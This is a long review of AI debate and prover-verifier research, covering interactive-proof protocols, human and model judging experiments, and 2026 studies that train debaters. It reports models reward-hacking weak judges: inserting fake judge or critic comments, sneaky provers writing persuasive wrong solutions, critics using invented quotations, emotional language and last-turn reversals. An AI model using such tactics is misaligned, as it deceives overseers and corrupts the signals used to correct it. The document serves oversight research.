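For a human oracle, *G*(*u*) would almost never be a question anyone could understand. A database is more promising, because a standard construction extends any table of bits to such a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point is a weighted sum of all the entries, so someone trustworthy has to compute it from the whole database rather than look up one web page.

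### Rewinding Alice

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography with an ability developers already have, which is to save a model's state and return to it. Alice encodes her answers and a full record of the computation so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places, but she doesn't send the result. To read an entry, the verifier restores her to the moment she finished encoding and asks for that entry alone. She can't adapt her answer to the verifier's other questions because she has no memory of them. This is close to cross-examination, with the verifier questioning copies of a single prover.

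For a robust computation, the number of questions to people is again of order 1/ε. The guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power, but fails if she can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. Guan and colleagues think it helps to avoid cryptography because AI systems are undermining some of its assumptions. They cite a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, but that attack doesn't concern hash functions, the main ingredient in step 2 above.

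| Protocol | Needs a truthful opponent | Other main condition | Human or oracle answers that the judge or verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent answers | Yes | Alice can write out every step | At most 1 |
| One prover, with hashing | No | Robust computation, liar can't break the hash | Order 1/ε |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | No | Polynomial oracle, liar can't break the cryptography | 1 |
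| One prover, with rewinding | No | Robust computation, verifier controls Alice's memory | Order 1/ε |

Guan and colleagues also ran their protocol, using the six-pixel digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. A program showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether the classifier guessed a given digit for most of them. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, on up to 50 images. The median number of oracle questions stayed between 74 and 80, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. With the most views, the verifier took about an eighth as long as the program, while Alice took about 60 times as long as the program.

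This shows that the protocol runs and what resources it uses, but not that the task requires it. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without Alice's help. They also chose images on which the vote was fairly one-sided. The formula for the sample size already predicts roughly 77 questions at the measured robustness of about 31%.

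### Running Bob inside the verifier

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız show in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that some debates amount to single-prover protocols. For any debate, one can build a new verifier that runs the honest Bob and the judge internally. Alice sends it the messages she would have sent in the debate, and it gives the judge's verdict. An honest Alice still wins because she would have won against this Bob, and a lying Alice still loses because he would have beaten her.

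The honest Bob must run in polynomial time, as he does in doubly-efficient debate. The result doesn't cover the 2018 game or cross-examination at full strength, where he may need far longer. In each round, each debater must choose a message before seeing the other's. If Alice's case depends on secret information, Bob must be able to play without it. Completeness only needs to hold against the honest Bob.

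Bob still serves a purpose despite the collapse, because without him the new verifier has to do his work as well as the judge's, and debate was meant to avoid that extra work. The collapse is useful for proving limits, because if no single-prover protocol can do something even with a slow verifier, then no debate with an efficient Bob can do it either.

### Secrets that a proof gives away

Chiesa and colleagues apply this to privacy. For example, an employer may want to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records. A proof is zero knowledge if the verifier learns from it only that the claim is true. Chiesa and colleagues show that some claims can't be proved with even a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn a lot but can't recover a complete set of data that would pass the check.

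Their counterexample resembles a search for a drug. A table has 2*ᵐ* rows, one for each possible molecule, and *m* columns, one for each test. A coin toss decides each entry, and a 0 means the molecule passes that test. Alice claims that some molecule passes every test, and wants to keep its structure secret.

1. Suppose no molecule passes every test. A lying Alice picks one at random, pretends that all its entries are 0, and argues exactly as an honest Alice would if that were true.
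2. The verifier must reject her. If the entries really were 0, it would have to accept the same messages.
3. The two situations differ only in that row, so the verifier must look at it to tell them apart.
4. Looking at the row means naming the molecule, so the verifier must have learned Alice's secret.

If the protocol gives wrong verdicts at most 1% of the time in each direction, the verifier can recover a passing molecule in at least 34% of random tables, and only about 37% of such tables contain exactly one passing molecule. The proof allows the verifier any polynomial amount of time, so it also applies to debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge can work it out together from what they have seen.

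This theorem is about one artificial computation with a random oracle, so many practical claims may still have private proofs. It also doesn't rule out a debate in which only the judge learns nothing. But human oversight has a similar problem, because a physician can't judge a medical record without reading it.

Chiesa and colleagues offer a way around the limit. Whoever answers the questions put to the oracle signs each answer digitally, and Alice proves in zero knowledge that she holds signed answers supporting her claim. The verifier never consults the oracle, and the method needs neither a truthful opponent nor a robust computation. It may be practical when the answers come from a laboratory or a database, but it doesn't save labour when they come from human judgement. In the other protocols Alice predicts what people would say, but here a person has to answer and sign every question,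 so a lawyer would have to read all 1,000 clauses of a contract.

A debate can also reveal information that isn't needed for the verdict. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The paper measures such hints in the version of doubly-efficient debate for random answers, where Alice states a probability at every step. She can reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting all her probabilities slightly up or down. For the least sensitive programs, a shift of up to 0.04 percentage points changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.04 percentage points would reveal the fact over some millions of steps. Letting Bob challenge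 the average error over about 256 steps would catch the largest of these shifts, but smaller ones could still leak information in a longer debate.

### Training provers and verifiers

Experiments with a single prover began before these 2026 theorems. Cem Anil and three colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. A weak verifier network learns to pick the right answer, while a stronger prover network learns to persuade it of a fixed answer, whether or not that answer is right. They proved that only some versions of the game have equilibria in which the verifier can rely on the prover's messages, and then trained small networks on two simple algorithmic tasks. The verifier remained robust when they froze it and optimised messages directly to fool it. This test is a fair approximation of soundness, but it can't rule out attacks that the optimisation failed to find.

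Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2024, using grade-school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. OpenAI reported that people checking such solutions under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors as on less heavily optimised ones. The researchers then trained three models in turn:

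- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check in limited time, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also notes, but people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. In the language of proofs, completeness carried over from the small verifier to people, but soundness did not. The experiment also differs from the formal model in that the prover sends one message and answers no questions, a single trained liar represents all possible liars, and the training uses known correct answers, which would not be available for overseeing harder tasks.

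The helpful prover's solutions were clearer but less accurate, and researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the model that solves the problems unchanged and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. Training was stable, and the solutions became more legible without losing accuracy, though the legibility gain is a qualitative judgement because the study had no human evaluation. Another possible cause of the tax, according to the paper, is that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason privately before writing its proof.

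Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day stay closer to complexity theory in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). They keep the definitions of completeness and soundness but restrict the prover and the verifier to specified sets of strategies, such as those that neural networks can represent. They also define zero knowledge in this setting, requiring that for every verifier a simulator can produce nearly the same conversation without the prover. In one experiment, neural networks work on a small version of Merlin's problem, telling whether two graphs are really different, and what they learn can be compared with a protocol known from theory. In another, language models check computer code. There is no such protocol for that task, and no theorem shows that a trained verifier would withstand a prover it had not encountered in training.

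Noga Amit and colleagues avoid that gap with self-proving models, which learn to prove their answers to a hand-written verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that soundness then holds against every prover, and that only the model's ability to convince the verifier is averaged over questions. Training can therefore make the model less useful but can't make the verifier accept more false answers. The method works only for problems that already have an interactive proof, so it excludes the questions of human judgement that Chen and colleagues designed their protocols for.

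## Experiments in which people and language models judge debates

Researchers test debate by holding debates on questions with known answers and counting how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. In the studies below, the debaters were either people or language models prompted with written instructions, and none had been trained to debate.

### A story the judge cannot read

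Most of the early studies used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the usual set-up, both debaters have read a science-fiction story but the judge hasn't. One debater argues for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. Each can show the judge short quotations, which software marks as genuine if they match the text. Because the story is fiction, general knowledge doesn't help the judge much.

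The first experiments gave the judge some access to the text and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read one argument for each of two answers, with neither argument responding to the other. The arguments did not help them answer correctly, and about a quarter of them mistrusted what they read. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them. The judges in these experiments could look at the text for 90 seconds, and may have learned more by skimming it than from the debaters. The experiments resembled the formal models only in having two fixed, opposing sides.

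Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the text completely and let each debate run until the judge chose to stop. They employed 19 people as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer. A judge who put probability *p* on the correct answer after *t* extra rounds scored

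log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

After two extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.25, and one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.42. Judges do best on average by reporting their honest probabilities, as under the scoring rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted in 2020.

The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst case of training on human approval, where people can't tell a true output from a false one. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, so the debates and consultancies are not perfectly matched.

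Consultancy's accuracy depends heavily on how well the consultant lies. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), apparently because it lied badly. This helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts.

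In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on the same kind of question. Their strongest debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with 150 words per debater in each. The judges were either language models or 21 people selected from 30 recruits.

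| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is some of the best evidence for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a liar could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find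 out.

### Missing information and missing computing power

In the theorems, the judge sees the same question as the debaters but can't carry out the long computation needed to answer it. In the story experiments, the judge lacks information, which a debater can supply by finding the right passage. A judge given the story could usually find the answer alone, since every annotator who read it without a time limit had answered the selected questions correctly.

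The closest formal counterpart is the judge in *Debate is efficient with your time*, who reads only a few bits of a long input. Michael and colleagues found that debates between people revealed an average of about 3.5% of the story, or roughly 970 characters, which is far more than the few dozen bits that the theorem allows for many computations. The theorem applies only if Alice writes out every step of the judge's own reasoning, and nobody knows how to do that for a reader's understanding of a story.

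The set-up also makes obfuscated arguments hard to construct, and Michael and colleagues did not find them to be a significant problem. A dishonest debater who misdescribes the plot usually contradicts a passage that the opponent has read. An error could stay hidden from both debaters only if the question were hard even for someone with the whole text.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap with nine sets of questions. Three sets had a hidden text, and six had nothing hidden, including sets on mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the judge.

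Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers without help. When the text was hidden, debate helped all the judges except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. When nothing was hidden and the questions had no images, the results were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
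- Gemma 7B did worse.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did worse.

A modest gain by one judge out of four could easily be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers tune models to answer questions, not to assess debates.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the 2018 theorem, in which additional statements extend the problems a judge can decide from P towards PSPACE. But extra rounds have that effect only if each one narrows the dispute, and these debaters wrote free text about the whole question in every round.

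Forcing a consultant to lie half the time may also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its answer, and it chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions. A judge who always agreed with it would be right 88% of the time but would never catch a mistake. The judges in the experiment were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When one debater chose its answer and another opposed it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

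### When a critic helps

Two years later, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal studied when debate helps a judge that has all the information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the baseline, a consultant model proposes and defends its own solution without a critic.

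They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Right verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy | Right verdicts the judge had checked: debate |
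|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's remarks without checking them. There were only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in each, so the data can't show which condition matters more.

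These conditions match those of the formal protocols, in which Bob must be able to find the error and the judge must check the step he points to. A critic who names an input on which a program fails does what Bob does in the 2018 example of the two circuits. Here too, later rounds made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. One counterexample is enough to show that a program has a bug, so this result is weak evidence about arguments that need many rounds to narrow down.

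The obfuscated-arguments problem comes from splitting an argument many times in succession. Elasky and colleagues say that it doesn't directly apply to their protocol, partly because, they say, the analysis of the problem assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That description of the analysis is wrong, but their protocol does avoid successive splits. An honest critic could still face a wrong solution whose flaw it can't find.

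### Debaters and judges with beliefs

In all these studies the researchers knew the right answer, and most of the studies assigned one debater to argue against it. A debater in that position isn't necessarily lying, since it might believe the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first asked four language models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which every model kept its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, with a fifth, less capable model as the judge.

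Models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the argument against that model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. When a model could choose a side and read a description of a judge who disagreed with it, it tended to choose the judge's side.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the study couldn't measure whether debate led to the truth. Being more persuasive about its own beliefs makes a debater more dangerous when those beliefs are false.

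How much debate helps also depends on the judge's beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after consultancy. Debate improved the accuracy of judges with mainstream views by up to 15.2 points, but it improved the accuracy of sceptics who had started out wrong by only 4.7 points.

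In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and 507 people took part in the study.

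People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group's gain is smaller than it looks, because the group began below chance. Tossing a coin would have raised these judges' accuracy to about 50%, and that rise is more than half of the improvement. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also low for choosing between two statements.

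The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without planted beliefs, the five commercial models started at 85% to 93% accuracy, probably because they already knew many of the facts. A judge that already knows the answer gains little from a debate and can be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but only GPT-5.2's change was significant among the commercial models. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%.

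### When the judge takes evidence at face value

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analysed debates of this looser kind before most of the experiments took place. In its model, the world is a long list of features, and the correct answer to the question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one true feature at a time, *N* each. The judge starts with some expectations and updates them correctly after each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to show. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better. Quotations in the story experiments work much like the revealed features in this model.

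If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the honest debater wins by revealing all of them. With *N* + 1 features, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose a contract has ten clauses, all of them fair, and the judge thinks each clause has a 50% chance of being fair. In five turns, Alice can show that five clauses are fair while Bob talks about something else. The judge then thinks the probability that the other five are all fair is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and sides with Bob.

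In the 2018 game, Alice would claim that all ten clauses are fair, and Bob would have to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey leave out such broad claims for simplicity, though they think that claims a debater stays committed to are critical to debate's success. In their model, Bob can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with Alice's case, which forces her to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix, and repeating this until the judge runs out of patience.

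Debate works much better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, because their weights add up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the judge starts at even odds, Alice's two best pieces multiply the odds in her favour by 4 and 3, and Bob's two best each halve them, then the final odds are (4 × 3)/(2 × 2), or 3 to 1, whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the result much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the 2025 experiments on matters of opinion, Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second speaker when debaters took turns, though Kenton and colleagues had found no significant effect of turn order on judge accuracy.

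Kovařík and Carey also propose modelling a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong expectations. If the judge in the example starts at 10 to 1 against Alice, the same evidence only shifts the odds to 10 to 3 against her, so she loses even though her evidence is stronger. More evidence could overcome this kind of bias, but a judge who misreads the evidence is a harder problem.

### The last small question

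The theorems assume that the judge is right about the final question, which the debaters have made as small as possible. None of these experiments tests that assumption, because none narrows a dispute to one small claim. The judge always reads the whole exchange before deciding. None of the studies in the table used recursion, or cross-examination with separate copies of a debater. Some judges could ask questions, but the debaters who answered had seen the whole exchange.

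| Study | Who sets the sides | Verified quotations | Probability or confidence stated by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Yes, by people |
| Kenton and colleagues | Researchers, or one debater | When the text was hidden | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers, or one debater | No | No |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Proposer and critic each choose | No, nothing was hidden | No |
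| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Researchers | No | Yes |

The mistakes people made suggest that smaller questions might help. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people in which the judge was wrong, and often found more than one cause. The judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38% of these debates, followed a false intuition in 29%, and stopped after one round in 25%. A shorter final dispute would leave less to overlook, but it wouldn't correct a false intuition. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the misjudged debates, so even skilled people fell well short of the best play that the theorems assume.

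Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. When they combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies showed no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to discuss a debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Discussion did help seven-member panels of different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, although those judges also had different personas.

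The UK AI Security Institute's remedy for systematic human errors requires an estimate of ε, the fraction of questions that people get wrong. These experiments don't provide one, because they measured error rates for whole debates rather than for single final claims. Researchers could at least measure ε on questions with known answers, by asking people to judge the kind of small claims that recursive debates end with.

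Even that figure could be too low for trained debaters who seek out people's mistakes. The most persuasive debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues chose each argument from 16 drafts, a mild form of such a search, and judges became more accurate. But those debaters could not choose which question to debate. Carro and colleagues note the same limit in their study, saying that because they fixed the statements to be debated, their results describe average performance and not the worst claim a debater could reach.

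## Experiments that train models by debate

Training debaters tests a judge much harder than prompting them does. Over thousands of debates, reinforcement learning strengthens any tactic that wins, including tricks nobody would have thought to put in a prompt.

The first attempts had mixed results. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) found no significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters on the QuALITY story questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain, on the same kind of question, but found none from training a lone consultant to persuade the judge. Both projects assigned the answers, so half the time a debater was learning to defend a wrong one. Experiments with assigned answers can show whether the judge's verdicts improve, but not whether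 debate teaches a model to give better answers itself. In 2026, several groups tested that by letting the model choose its answer.

### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts serve as the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

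One model played both debaters:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads her solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

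The researchers had the true answers but used them in these debates only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained the model without Bob, and with the true answers in place of the judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is only 2.1 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They give more weight to the results after the peak, where Alice's accuracy fell without Bob, even as her reward kept rising, but levelled off near the peak with him. On tasks without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop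 there, so a method that keeps it near the peak would be valuable.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Write TP and FP for the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice solves 75 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts all 75 right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.40. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

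The transcripts show that the lone Alice learned to fool the judge by adding comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The Alice who faced Bob didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

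Alice also learned more slowly in the set-up with Bob. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. At any given step, she had therefore had much less practice at fooling the judge than the Alice trained without Bob. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of the delay in hacking came from slower learning.

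Another test suggests that slow learning isn't the whole explanation. The researchers matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later Alices did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later Bobs did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and Alice's accuracy held steady. The two also didn't cycle through strategies in response to each other, an instability that Barnes and colleagues had feared from cross-examination, although this game is much simpler.

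### What Bob learned

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising any excess. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge by default. But a word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

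Even within the limit, only some of Bob's critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. One version of his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did later, because his reward depended only on getting Alice's answer rejected.

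Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob can behave like a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In the theorems' terms, they put soundness first, which means Alice may have to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution to win even when she is right. They are less happy with Bob's bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, which look like attempts to hack the judge.

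Bob could recognise errors better than he could convey them. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

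The rules may have contributed to this difficulty. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, but a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem itself, whereas in the formal protocols it would only have to check the disputed step.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge did worst without Bob, better with him, and best when Alice could also reply to his critique. With her reply, Alice's accuracy was almost as high as it was with the ordinary judge and no reply. With the ordinary judge, her reply made no difference.

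Extra rounds had made little difference in most experiments with untrained debaters, so this result is some of the better evidence that they help. But the exchange did not narrow the dispute as the 2018 theorem requires. Bob bluffed, often by making up quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without her reply.

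In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. With the weakened judge, this happened even when they also told Bob to mislead the judge, although the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a habit acquired in training may be harder to override than an instruction in a prompt.

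### A critic that changes sides at the end

A smaller study found the same kind of hacking, but without a stable judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained Qwen3-30B debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version Bob wrote a single critique, and in a longer version Alice then replied and Bob spoke again. Alice's accuracy rose in both versions and ended between the accuracy from training with the judge alone and that from training with the true answers.

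In the longer version with the Llama judge, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to call every solution inadequate in strong, emotional language. He also learned to agree with Alice in his first critique and then declare her solution incorrect in his last turn, when she could no longer answer.

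Alice can learn from a judge this bad because she attempts each problem eight times, and the training method measures each attempt's reward against the average of the eight. If the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, Alice still gets a higher reward on average by being right, and the training signal disappears only if Bob wins every time.

Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which give Bob no reward for honesty and let him have the last word. They suggest penalising him when Alice can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both debaters write their final statements simultaneously. They used a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic, so they treat the gain in accuracy only as an early sign that the approach might work.

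### Picking the best of fifty

Training runs are expensive and hard to control, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a substitute. Its *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) leaves the models unchanged and selects among their outputs. Alice writes 50 solutions to a problem, Bob writes 50 critiques of each, and Alice can write 20 replies to each critique. A judge scores every path through this tree.

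To imitate training, the researchers shift probability towards the outputs that score well. If someone draws *n* outputs at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeps the best, the output that ranks *r*-th from the bottom wins with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution wins about 18% of the time. The researchers first select the critiques that most weaken each solution, then the solutions that hold up best against those critiques. This is the two-statement game from 2018, played with a sample of statements instead of all possible ones.

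The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater, on 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate. An ordinary, unselected critic prevented this. Adding Alice's reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

But selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the accuracy of Alice's answers. Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that a better critic is useful, because the estimates grow noisier as selection gets stronger, and the benefit might appear only once Alice has learned to exploit an ordinary critic.

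### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Tasks | Difficult competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, formal proofs, puzzles |
| How debaters improve | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
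| Judge's verdicts under pressure | Stable with a word limit on Bob | Increasingly reject correct answers | A critic reduces hacking on code and proofs |
| Alice's answers, compared with no critic | Slightly better | Better with the weaker judge | Usually better, with no clear gain from optimising the critic |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve and assess most of the MATH problems, so it had little to learn except persuasion. This may be part of the explanation. The two features that Wells and colleagues point to can't fully explain the difference, because Bob also gained nothing from honesty and had the last word in the main DeepMind game.

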